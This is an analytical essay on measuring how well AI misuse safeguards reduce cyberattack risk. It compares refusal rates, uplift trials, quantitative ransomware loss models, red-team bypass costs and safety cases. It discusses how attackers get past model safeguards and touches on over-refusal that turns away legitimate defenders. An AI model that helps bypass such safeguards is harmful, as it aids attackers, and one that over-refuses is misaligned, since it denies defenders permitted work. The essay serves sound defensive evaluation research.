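In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main cyber risk from frontier models is that they could make attacks that were already possible cheap enough to become common. For example, finding a previously unknown flaw can take an expert months, so attacks that use such flaws have been limited to groups with a lot of money.

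The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, compare their method to measuring inflation. Economists track the price of a fixed basket of goods, and the framework tracks the cost of a basket of typical attacks. It has four stages:

1. Choose representative attacks. The researchers selected seven types, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks.
2. Find the bottlenecks, which are the stages that cost attackers the most time, effort or skill. The researchers used records of real breaches and asked experts to estimate relative costs.
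3. Design tests of whether a model makes those stages cheaper.
4. Run the tests and combine the results into a score for how much the model could lower the cost of attacks.

A large saving on a minor stage of an attack does little to reduce the cost of the whole attack. If writing malware accounts for 10% of the cost and AI makes it 90% cheaper, the whole attack becomes only 9% cheaper. Halving the cost of finding a way in would make the attack 30% cheaper if that stage accounts for 60% of the total.

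Lower costs can also increase harm without raising anyone's success rate. Suppose an attempted ransomware attack costs $3,000 in skilled labour and has a 2% chance of earning $100,000. The attacker loses $1,000 per attempt on average, so has no reason to continue. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite an estimate by METR, an organization that tests AI models, that AI did tasks within its ability for about a thirtieth of the cost of human labour. At that rate, each attempt would cost $100 and make an average profit of $1,900. A trial that recorded only how many people completed the attack would show no uplift, even though attackers would now have reason to repeat it hundreds of times.

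Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash with their framework, and the model solved 11 of 50 challenges. They concluded that models of that time mainly helped attackers work faster and at greater scale. The result is far out of date, but the method still works with newer models.

### From single steps to expected losses

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, go further and estimate losses in dollars. Most of the main authors work at SaferAI, a research organization. They modelled nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state, with the same basic formula:

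expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

For each scenario, they first estimate the four quantities as they would be without useful AI. They then ask how each would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. Finally, a computer draws thousands of values from the ranges the experts gave and calculates the loss each time, which produces a range of possible losses. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, sets out the general method.

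One scenario concerns criminal groups of about ten people who attack small and medium-sized companies with ransomware. They also steal data and threaten to publish it. The model assumes that an attack succeeds only if every step does. These are the most likely values without AI:

| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Finding targets and preparing tools | 100% |
| Getting into the network | 60% |
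| Running malicious code | 50% |
| Gaining more control over the system | 70% |
| Finding valuable data and systems | 85% |
| Moving to other computers | 65% |
| Collecting data | 90% |
| Staying in contact with the malware | 90% |
| Sending the data out | 85% |
| Encrypting the victim's files | 80% |

Multiplying these values gives about a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds technically. Murray and colleagues estimate that there are most likely 10 such groups, each making 200 attempts a year, and that about 30% of victims pay. This would mean 2,000 attempts, about 128 successful attacks and about 38 ransom payments a year. The groups hope to get roughly $100,000 per ransom on average, which would bring the yearly total to about $3.8 million. Victims would also bear the cost of repairs and lost business.

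The formula converts uplift at one step into a change in losses. If AI raised the chance of getting into the network from 60% to 80%, a third more attacks would succeed. Raising the chance of collecting data from 90% to 100% would increase successful attacks by only a ninth. Small gains also compound. If AI increased the number of attackers, the attempts each one made, their chance of success and the damage per attack by 20% each, expected losses would roughly double.

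The risk models estimated that the best AI of late 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest relative rise in amateur phishing. In these estimates, AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, which differs from the pattern in the uplift trials. But the trials measured whether people could complete tasks, while the risk models also include how many people attack and how often.

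Expected losses fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. This partly reflects how the researchers turned estimates into averages. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they used the formula

mean = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

If the most likely number of attackers is 10 and the range is 1 to 40, the mean is 13.5. If an estimator thinks AI makes no difference and keeps 10 as the most likely number, but gives a narrower range of 5 to 15, the mean falls to 10. The model would then show AI reducing the number of attackers by about a quarter, even though the estimator expected no change.

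### The weakest inputs

Attackers don't publish their failures, and victims often hide successful attacks, so Murray and colleagues had to use a series of assumptions to arrive at their figure of 10 ransomware groups. They started with 700 affiliates, the criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by others. They assumed that about a third were groups of the right size, that 40% of these groups targeted companies of the right size, that 40% of the groups still counted both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those broke in by the chosen method. If each of these shares were actually 50% larger, there would be about 50 groups instead of 10.

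The estimate of 200 attempts a year is also uncertain. The researchers calculated 150 from the time an attack takes, 350 from past successes and 400 from how often a group would need to be paid. For the last two figures, they assumed that 10% of attempts succeed. Their table implies 6.4%, which would raise the figure from past successes to about 550.

Linking benchmark scores to real attacks depends on judgement. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached agreed to take part, and they estimated the effects of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five different experts. In the one scenario that both assessed, the model's probability estimates were close to the human experts', but some of its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the human experts' estimates of the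 total increase in risk were more than ten times as large as the model's. If the same bias affected the other eight scenarios, their results could be far too low.

For judging safeguards, the most important omission is that the models assume every attacker has full access to the AI's abilities. Murray and colleagues justify this by pointing to reports that people could still get past the safeguards of leading models. They suggest adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. If that probability is a, the formula becomes roughly

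expected loss = loss without AI + a × (loss with unrestricted AI − loss without AI)

Suppose annual losses would be $10 million without AI and $25 million if every attacker had unrestricted access. Safeguards that kept out 60% of attackers would reduce the loss to $16 million. Red-team results could help estimate the share of attackers who would get access, but the tests would need to cover the kind of attacker in the scenario, since a novice and a criminal group would have very different chances of getting past the safeguards.

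The models also leave out new defences. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a later model of harm from AI, leaves them out too, so it treats its result as an upper bound. It recommends replacing expert guesses with data from insurance claims, surveys of victims and the incident reports that laws such as the EU AI Act require.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. Their risk models are more useful for finding the source of a disagreement. Two people who disagree about whether a safeguard is worthwhile can find out whether they differ about the number of attackers, the uplift at a particular step or the damage.

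### What observed misuse can show

Developers can see some real attacks because the attackers use their products. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, collected by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. People asked for help with malicious scripts, fraudulent business emails, researching published flaws and finding sensitive documents in large stores of data. Many of these requests resemble the small technical questions in Lukošiūtė and Swanda's experiment more than the explicit requests for ransomware in older test sets, so refusal tests should include many small technical questions.

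Anthropic has reported more serious cases. Its August 2025 threat report described extortion and ransomware built with AI, and in November 2025 it disclosed an espionage campaign. In June 2026, it wrote about 832 accounts it had banned.

Reports like these show that some attackers have adopted AI, which no laboratory trial can show. They also show which steps attackers want help with. But they don't show that the attackers would have failed without the model, because there is no control group. Some might have succeeded more slowly or with another tool.

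The number of banned accounts is a poor measure of how much misuse occurs. If a developer bans 832 accounts for misuse, the total number of accounts misusing its model is 1,664 if it catches half of them and 8,320 if it catches a tenth. Bans would also double if misuse stayed the same and the developer became twice as good at detecting it. A rising number of bans may therefore mean that safeguards are improving, that more attackers are getting past them, or both.

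Careful attackers are the least likely to appear in these reports. Google DeepMind's framework is based partly on data about how state-linked groups already known to Google used Gemini, and that data can't include groups nobody has identified. A developer also can't see what people do with another company's model or with an open-weight model on their own computers. Lukošiūtė and Swanda warn that developers will see less misuse if open-weight models keep up with closed ones, because safeguards on open-weight models are easier to bypass. A developer might then report a fall in misuse only because attackers had switched to other models.

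Investigators who respond to break-ins can fill some of this gap because they investigate from the victim's side, whichever model the attacker used. They may still find no sign of AI, since code written by a model can look much like code written by a person.

### Marginal risk and open-weight models

Marginal risk, unlike the uplift measured in most trials, accounts for the other models an attacker could use instead. Amazon uses this idea in its safety framework, where the cyber threshold concerns uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools", according to the Frontier Model Forum.

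The same reasoning applies to safeguards. In the earlier example, 8% of people succeeded with the safeguarded model and 25% with the helpful-only version, so the safeguards seemed to prevent 17 percentage points of uplift. But people who are refused can switch to an open-weight model. If pₒ is the share who would succeed with the best open-weight model, then

uplift really prevented = pₕ − the larger of pₛ and pₒ

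If 20% would succeed with the open-weight model, the safeguards lower the success rate by only 5 percentage points, from 25% to 20%. Once open-weight models reach 25%, the safeguards no longer reduce success on this task, even if the frontier model still refuses every request.

AISI estimated in July 2026 that two leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. If that gap persists, an open-weight model released between August and November 2026 would match what the best closed model could do in April. In that case, safeguards on a closed model may delay misuse more than they prevent it.

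The delay may be longer in practice. Novices may not know how to run a large open-weight model or be able to afford the hardware. Criminals may also take months to adopt a new tool, judging by the phishing figures. By then, the best closed models will have advanced further, and their safeguards will still cover the newest abilities.

Marginal risk can also mislead if every developer uses it to excuse its own release. Suppose five models appear in turn, and each raises attackers' success rate by 3 percentage points over the one before. Each developer could say its model added little, but together the models would have raised the rate by 15 points. Developers should therefore report uplift over both the internet alone and the best available model. Releasing an open-weight model changes the comparison for every later developer, because the company can't withdraw the files once people have copied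 them.

### What defenders do with the time

A delay is valuable if defenders use it to find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) tests whether defenders did this after April 2026, when Anthropic gave large American companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. It compares 13 organizations that had access (including IBM, which joined in May) mainly with Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic's rules excluded.

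The companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the comparison group. They disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws and took no longer to fix those reported to them. This is fairly strong evidence that restricted access helped some defenders. It is less certain how much of the increase came from the model, since Anthropic chose the companies and Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules.

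Disclosing a flaw can also help attackers, because they learn where to look. Mosk found no sign that attackers exploited the extra flaws. The share of flaws exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds, or 0.9 percentage points, from the earlier rate of 1.4%.

The number of exploited flaws did not change, so that fall doesn't mean there were fewer attacks. Suppose attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 disclosed flaws, or 1.4%. If companies then disclose 2,500 flaws and attackers still exploit 14, the share drops 60%, to 0.56%. The extra repairs may still prevent later attacks, particularly once attackers have models that could have found the same flaws. Mosk's data cover too short a period to test this.

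The benefits were also uneven. Independent researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, did not have access to Mythos Preview. Those who had worked only on the participating companies' software reported 57% fewer flaws in that software after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. This shift may have partly protected companies without access. But firms in China and Russia could not use the model, and their customers include people in other countries.

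A fix for a flaw protects people only after they install the update, and Mosk could not observe whether they did. According to Murray and colleagues, two British agencies reported in 2023 that criminals often have a working exploit within a week of a patch and that 10% of devices may still be unpatched after four months. If open-weight models are four months behind frontier models, attackers could have comparable tools before those devices are patched.

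## Whether one measure is enough

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before anyone can see its effect on real attacks. They can rely on refusal rates, uplift trials or both. Evaluators often act as if one measure were enough, for example by ranking models on a single score, though few people claim this outright.

### The argument for refusal rates alone

Public leaderboards come closest to this position in practice. Artificial Analysis's index, for instance, ranks models by which requests they refuse and which they answer. To treat such a ranking as proof that safeguards work, someone would have to accept three premises:

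1. A safeguard's job is to refuse harmful requests.
2. A prepared set of requests is a fair sample of what attackers would ask.
3. Refusing a request prevents harm.

Refusing requests is only one way to prevent misuse. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer with six safeguards, including identity checks, account bans and rewards for people who report weaknesses. Only two of the six, refusal training and filters, decline individual requests. To make a refusal rate cover more of the safeguards, evaluators could test the whole product and count every request from a banned account as refused. That would work only if the testers behaved like real users over several weeks, which a list of separate requests can't reproduce.

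A prepared set also leaves out attackers who change their approach after each refusal. Developers can partly address this by making the test harder. For its refusal tests of Astra, OpenAI had half of the adversarial prompts written by an attacker model that it had not used in training. In another test, the attackers could respond to Astra's answers over several turns, and Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. This addresses the problem well, but such a test measures how well the model resists a given amount of effort, which is closer to red-teaming than to an ordinary refusal rate.

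The third premise is the weakest, because a refusal prevents nothing if the answer would have been useless or if another model supplies it. Developers can reply that they control only their own products and shouldn't help an attacker just because someone else would. That is a good reason to refuse, but it isn't evidence that refusing reduces harm. A refusal rate can show whether a model follows its developer's policy on the tested requests, but not whether the policy reduces harm.

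### The argument for uplift alone

Aguirre and colleagues go some way towards this position. They recommend that regulators require developers to report how much uplift their models could provide, though they see studies with people as one standard part of an assessment and not the whole of it. The stronger claim, that uplift is enough, also needs three premises:

1. Only a change in what attackers achieve matters.
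2. A trial with volunteers can measure that change.
3. If the public product gives no uplift, its safeguards are good enough.

One objection to the first premise is that safeguards also affect defenders. A filter that turns away thousands of security professionals does harm even if it stops every attacker. Supporters of the premise could reply that those professionals would have fixed flaws, so turning them away eventually helps attackers and counts as uplift. That may be right in principle, but no trial could trace the effect from a refused question to a later break-in.

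Trials also measure only part of the change in what attackers achieve. Murray and colleagues distinguish "efficacy uplift" (a higher chance that an attack succeeds) from "volume uplift" (more attacks) and "target uplift" (the ability to attack larger and better-defended victims). Researchers could learn something about volume uplift by timing participants, and about target uplift by giving them harder targets, but they couldn't observe how many extra attacks a criminal group would launch with the time it saved.

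Even a reliable finding of no uplift can stop being true a week later if someone publishes a way around the safeguards. An uplift trial also wouldn't show whether defeating the safeguards takes ten minutes or ten weeks, even if it included a group using a helpful-only model.

### The argument for using both

Krishna and colleagues describe how Amazon assessed the safety of Nova Premier using automated benchmarks, expert red-teaming and uplift studies. In the human testing for cyberattacks, Amazon's own security teams tried to get malware from the model and to find unknown flaws with its help. This is closer to red-teaming than to an uplift trial with a control group.

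The argument for combining refusal rates with uplift studies is that they measure different things, that developers need both, and that together they are enough.

An uplift trial of the public product doesn't replace a refusal test, even though the trial's result already includes the effect of refusals. In RAND's trial, half of the participants with AI had a request refused. But if uplift rose from 3 to 8 percentage points after an update, the developer couldn't tell from the trial alone whether the model was refusing less, or refusing as often as before and giving better answers. A refusal test on the same requests would help the developer find the cause.

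A more practical objection is that uplift trials can take more than 20,000 hours of participants' time. But a developer can run refusal tests on every version of a model and reserve trials for versions that are much more capable than earlier ones.

The claim that refusal rates and uplift studies are enough is harder to defend. Two products could have the same refusal rate and show the same uplift in a trial, yet an expert might bypass one product's safeguards in ten minutes and the other's in seven hours. Developers could reply that the weaker product will show more uplift once attackers find the flaw, but by then it is already in use.

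### Four combinations of refusal and uplift

Each measure can mislead a developer who uses it alone. In the table, uplift means uplift from the public product, with its safeguards on.

| Refusal rate | Uplift | Wrong conclusion from the refusal rate alone | Wrong conclusion from uplift alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The safeguards protect the public | The model must be answering openly malicious requests |
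| High | Low | The refusals are keeping attackers from succeeding | The model would be harmless without safeguards |
| Low | High | The model is no more dangerous than others that refuse as little | Attackers must have defeated the safeguards |
| Low | Low | The model is too dangerous to release | The safeguards work |

A model can have both a high refusal rate and high uplift if it refuses 98% of openly malicious requests but answers the small technical questions that an attacker needs. If access to the model raises attackers' success rate from 5% to 25%, a developer that measures only refusals will miss the danger. Measuring only uplift would reveal the danger but not its source, so the developer might make the model stricter about every request that mentions malware. That would block more defenders while the model kept answering the attackers' technical questions.

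A model with a high refusal rate and low uplift may have effective safeguards, or it may be too weak to help much with malware. A developer that has measured only uplift could mistake the first case for the second, and then relax the filters or publish the model's weights. If 25% of people would succeed at the malware task with a helpful-only version of the model, which has no refusal training, either decision would release a dangerous tool.

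When a model rarely refuses malware requests and provides high uplift, both measures indicate a problem. But the refusal rate alone doesn't distinguish this model from one that complies with every request but answers badly, so the developer may not treat the problem as urgent. With only the uplift result, the developer might spend weeks looking for a sophisticated bypass, even though attackers got help by asking directly.

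Nova Premier's biology results show how a developer can accept a low refusal rate. According to Krishna and colleagues, the model directly answered 44 prompts (61%) in the category that experts had marked as ones it should definitely not answer. The outside specialists concluded that it had an ability necessary but not sufficient for crossing Amazon's threshold for biological threats, and Amazon judged the model safe to release. Someone who looked only at the refusals would probably have disagreed. However, the specialists based their conclusion on ratings of answers, not on a controlled trial, and a more capable successor that refused just as rarely could be dangerous.

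### Whether effort is the missing link

A fourth position is that evaluators should concentrate on how much effort it takes to defeat the safeguards. An attacker has to weigh the value of a model's help against the effort of getting it. Uplift is evidence of the value, and red-teaming is much better evidence of the effort than a refusal rate is. FAR.AI, for instance, estimated that the cost of defeating the safeguards of four leading models ranged from $58 to more than $14,000.

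The effort needed to get past safeguards means little unless it is compared with the time the AI's help would save. Ten hours of work is too much for an answer that saves one hour, but trivial for one that saves six months. Clymer and colleagues note that a developer may not need a detailed model in extreme cases, such as when getting past the safeguards clearly takes longer than the help would save. In less obvious cases, the developer has to estimate both the effort and the time saved.

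A measurement from before release can also go out of date, so developers would have to keep testing and repairing the safeguards. Even then, as Timm and colleagues point out, attackers may turn to a weaker model. Red-team effort therefore connects refusals to harm only in an analysis that also includes the attackers' other options.

### A safety case for misuse safeguards

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes two kinds for misuse. In the first, the developer argues that the model lacks the ability to cause serious harm. In the second, the developer argues that safeguards prevent people from using a dangerous ability. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out the first argument. OpenAI could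 make that argument for GPT-5.2-Codex, but no longer for Astra.

Clymer and colleagues, including researchers from Redwood Research and AISI, develop the argument from safeguards. They assume that the helpful-only model is dangerous and ask how much risk remains once the developer adds safeguards. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the method.

The developer defines the harm by choosing a route to it, a type of attacker and a limit on acceptable risk. Clymer and colleagues consider novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on an attempt. A developer might set the limit at $3 million a year in extra expected damage.

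Experts write requests that represent what a novice would need. This is difficult for malware because it can cause harm in so many ways. Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing malware tasks that are especially easy or close to legitimate programming. If red-teamers can't get help with those, they probably can't get help with other malware tasks.

**Measuring the effort.** Red-teamers try to get useful answers from the safeguarded model, and the developer records how long each answer takes. Graders score the answers from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the helpful-only model would give. The red-teamers keep their accounts throughout, but the developer tells them when it would have banned them. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account, and the developer adds that time for each ban. If three useful answers take 8 hours and lead to two bans, and each new account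 takes 8 hours, the total is 24 hours, or three working days.

**Estimate the remaining risk.** Experts estimate how many novices will try, how long each will persist and how likely they are to succeed after a given time. Clymer and colleagues then assume that safeguards slow novices down without otherwise changing what they do:

chance with safeguards after (working time + time spent defeating safeguards) = chance with the helpful-only model after the same working time

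If a novice can use three answers a day, each day of progress now costs three further days, so the whole attempt takes four times as long. Without the bans it would take twice as long. Suppose that the chance of success with the helpful-only model is 1% after 15 days, 2% after 30 days, 10% after 60, 20% after 120 and 40% after 240. For 100 novices a year, the results would be:

| Time before giving up | Novices | No AI | Helpful-only model | Refusals and filters | Refusals, filters and bans |
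|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 50 | 1% | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| 120 days | 30 | 2% | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 240 days | 20 | 5% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Expected successes | 100 | 2.1 | 19 | 8 | 3.1 |

If each success causes $1 million in damage, the helpful-only model adds $16.9 million a year to the damage expected without AI. Refusals and filters reduce this to $5.9 million, which is still above the limit. Adding bans reduces it to $1 million, so the developer could release the model. (As printed, the paper's formula for risk without AI uses the helpful-only success curve, but its definitions make clear that the curve without AI is meant.)

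After release, red-teamers keep looking for ways around the safeguards, including methods that other people have shared or sold. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. When Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards, the risk took three months to cross the limit, so a one-month response was fast enough.

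The developer then combines the evidence to argue that the model raises serious risk only through the route the developer studied, that the safeguards and the response plan keep that risk below the limit, and that the safeguards will stay in place.

The argument depends most on the assumption that attacks take long enough for the developer to respond. When someone publishes a method for defeating a safeguard, the effort needed to defeat it can fall from days to minutes. The argument still holds in that case only because novices need weeks or months to cause harm.

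This assumption is much less plausible for malware than for biological weapons. RAND's agent solved each of its practice challenges in less than an hour. In the example, about 8 of the 100 attempts would occur each month. If the safeguards failed for a month and each attempt could quickly reach a 40% chance of success, about three would succeed, which is roughly the limit for the whole year. If the developer restored the safeguards within a day, the expected number of successes would fall to about 0.1. Agents might also allow attackers to make many more attempts, but the model uses a fixed number.

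Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their method is a toy model with highly uncertain inputs and doesn't yet handle fast attacks. If 400 novices tried each year instead of 100, the extra damage in the example would be $4 million and the same safeguards would no longer be enough. An error of that size is plausible, since Murray and colleagues needed many assumptions to estimate the number of ransomware groups. Cautious inputs reduce the risk of approving an unsafe model, but Clymer and colleagues warn that too much caution would cause false alarms and burden developers unnecessarily.

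### AISI's five steps

The safety case builds on a more general process that AISI published in February 2025. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop.
2. List the safeguards, including those that limit access and those that keep the others effective.
3. Gather evidence that the safeguards work.
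4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why.

AISI lists red-teaming, prepared test sets and automated attacks as examples of evidence. The list is open-ended, but it doesn't mention uplift trials. AISI also recommends that outsiders either gather some of the evidence or check it.

The first step does the most to stop a developer from choosing a convenient measure afterwards. A developer that has promised to stop novices from completing ransomware attacks can't show this with a refusal rate alone. But the process doesn't set a pass mark, so two developers could follow all five steps with the same evidence and reach opposite decisions. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* notes this gap and presents the safety case as one way to link test results to a limit on risk.

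### What frameworks require and developers report

Developers' safety frameworks define thresholds mainly by what a model can do. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Google's threshold is "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic's threshold covers the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for instance by developing complex malware. Anthropic issued a new version of its policy in 2026, so this wording may have changed. OpenAI's High and Critical levels depend more on automation, so a model could reach either one without any trial of its effect on people.

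None of these thresholds contains a number for uplift or mentions a refusal rate. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that words such as "significant" leave developers to judge how much uplift is acceptable.

The thresholds determine when a model needs stronger safeguards, but developers also need a standard for when those safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids releasing a High model until safeguards "sufficiently" minimize the associated risks. A Critical model must also meet this requirement during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

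OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that its framework would change, and reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases. The November post mostly concerns models that act without permission, and a safety case on that subject wouldn't show that the safeguards stop human attackers.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists both red-teaming and human uplift studies as examples of evaluation methods, but doesn't require every developer to use both. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models subject to the EU AI Act and overlaps with the company's own framework.

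The newest system cards contain more than a single refusal rate. Besides Astra's refusal rate of 91.5%, OpenAI reports how well the model resists repeated attempts and how often it refuses harmless requests. But none of these results measures whether the model helps people complete more attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) partly attributes gaps in the evidence on safeguards to the speed of AI development, which makes realistic evaluation difficult.

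### Matching measures to decisions

To compare two versions of a filter, a developer should run both on the same harmful and legitimate requests and repeat the attacks that red-teamers found earlier. An uplift trial would be far too insensitive, because it would need about 2,550 people per group to reliably detect a drop in attackers' success rate from 8% to 6%. The refusal test could show within hours which requests the new filter handles differently.

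Different access tiers require different evidence. A low refusal rate on exploit requests is a fault in a public product but may be what verified security testers need. For each tier, the developer should measure what the model lets people do, how often it refuses the intended users, and how hard it is for an impostor to get access. The developer could measure the last with the method Clymer and colleagues used to test account bans.

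OpenAI's specialist model shows why the first measurement matters. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), GPT-6 Cyber outperformed Astra on most cyber tasks, including those that Astra did not refuse. The restricted tier therefore gives customers a more capable model as well as fewer refusals. In tests without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber avoided attacking a service outside its assigned task 99.93% of the time. This result is reassuring about the agent's own behaviour, but it does not measure whether a customer has an honest purpose.

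A release decision should begin with tests of the helpful-only model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists, among the features that developers' policies share, tests that don't underestimate a model's full abilities. If the helpful-only model can't do serious damage, the developer can release the safeguarded version even if its refusals are imperfect. Otherwise, the developer needs to know how much effort it takes to defeat the safeguards, how quickly it can repair them, and how much more attackers would gain from this model than from others they could use. A high refusal rate can't make up for a bad result on any of these.

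Developers often have to decide before an uplift trial could finish. They can use a safety case that draws on a wide range of inputs, and restrict the most dangerous abilities until they have better evidence. OpenAI planned a similar precaution for Astra, offering its advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first.

Regulators need evidence they can compare across companies. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* argues that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective or to compare them across models. Agreement will probably be even harder to reach in cybersecurity, because many requests there have legitimate uses.

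If a regulator asked for only one measure, a developer could train its model on the refusal test or run an uplift trial too small to detect an effect. A regulator should therefore ask for refusal rates for both harmful and legitimate requests, the time and skill that red-teamers needed to get past the safeguards, and uplift with its margin of error. It should also have an independent team repeat some of the tests.
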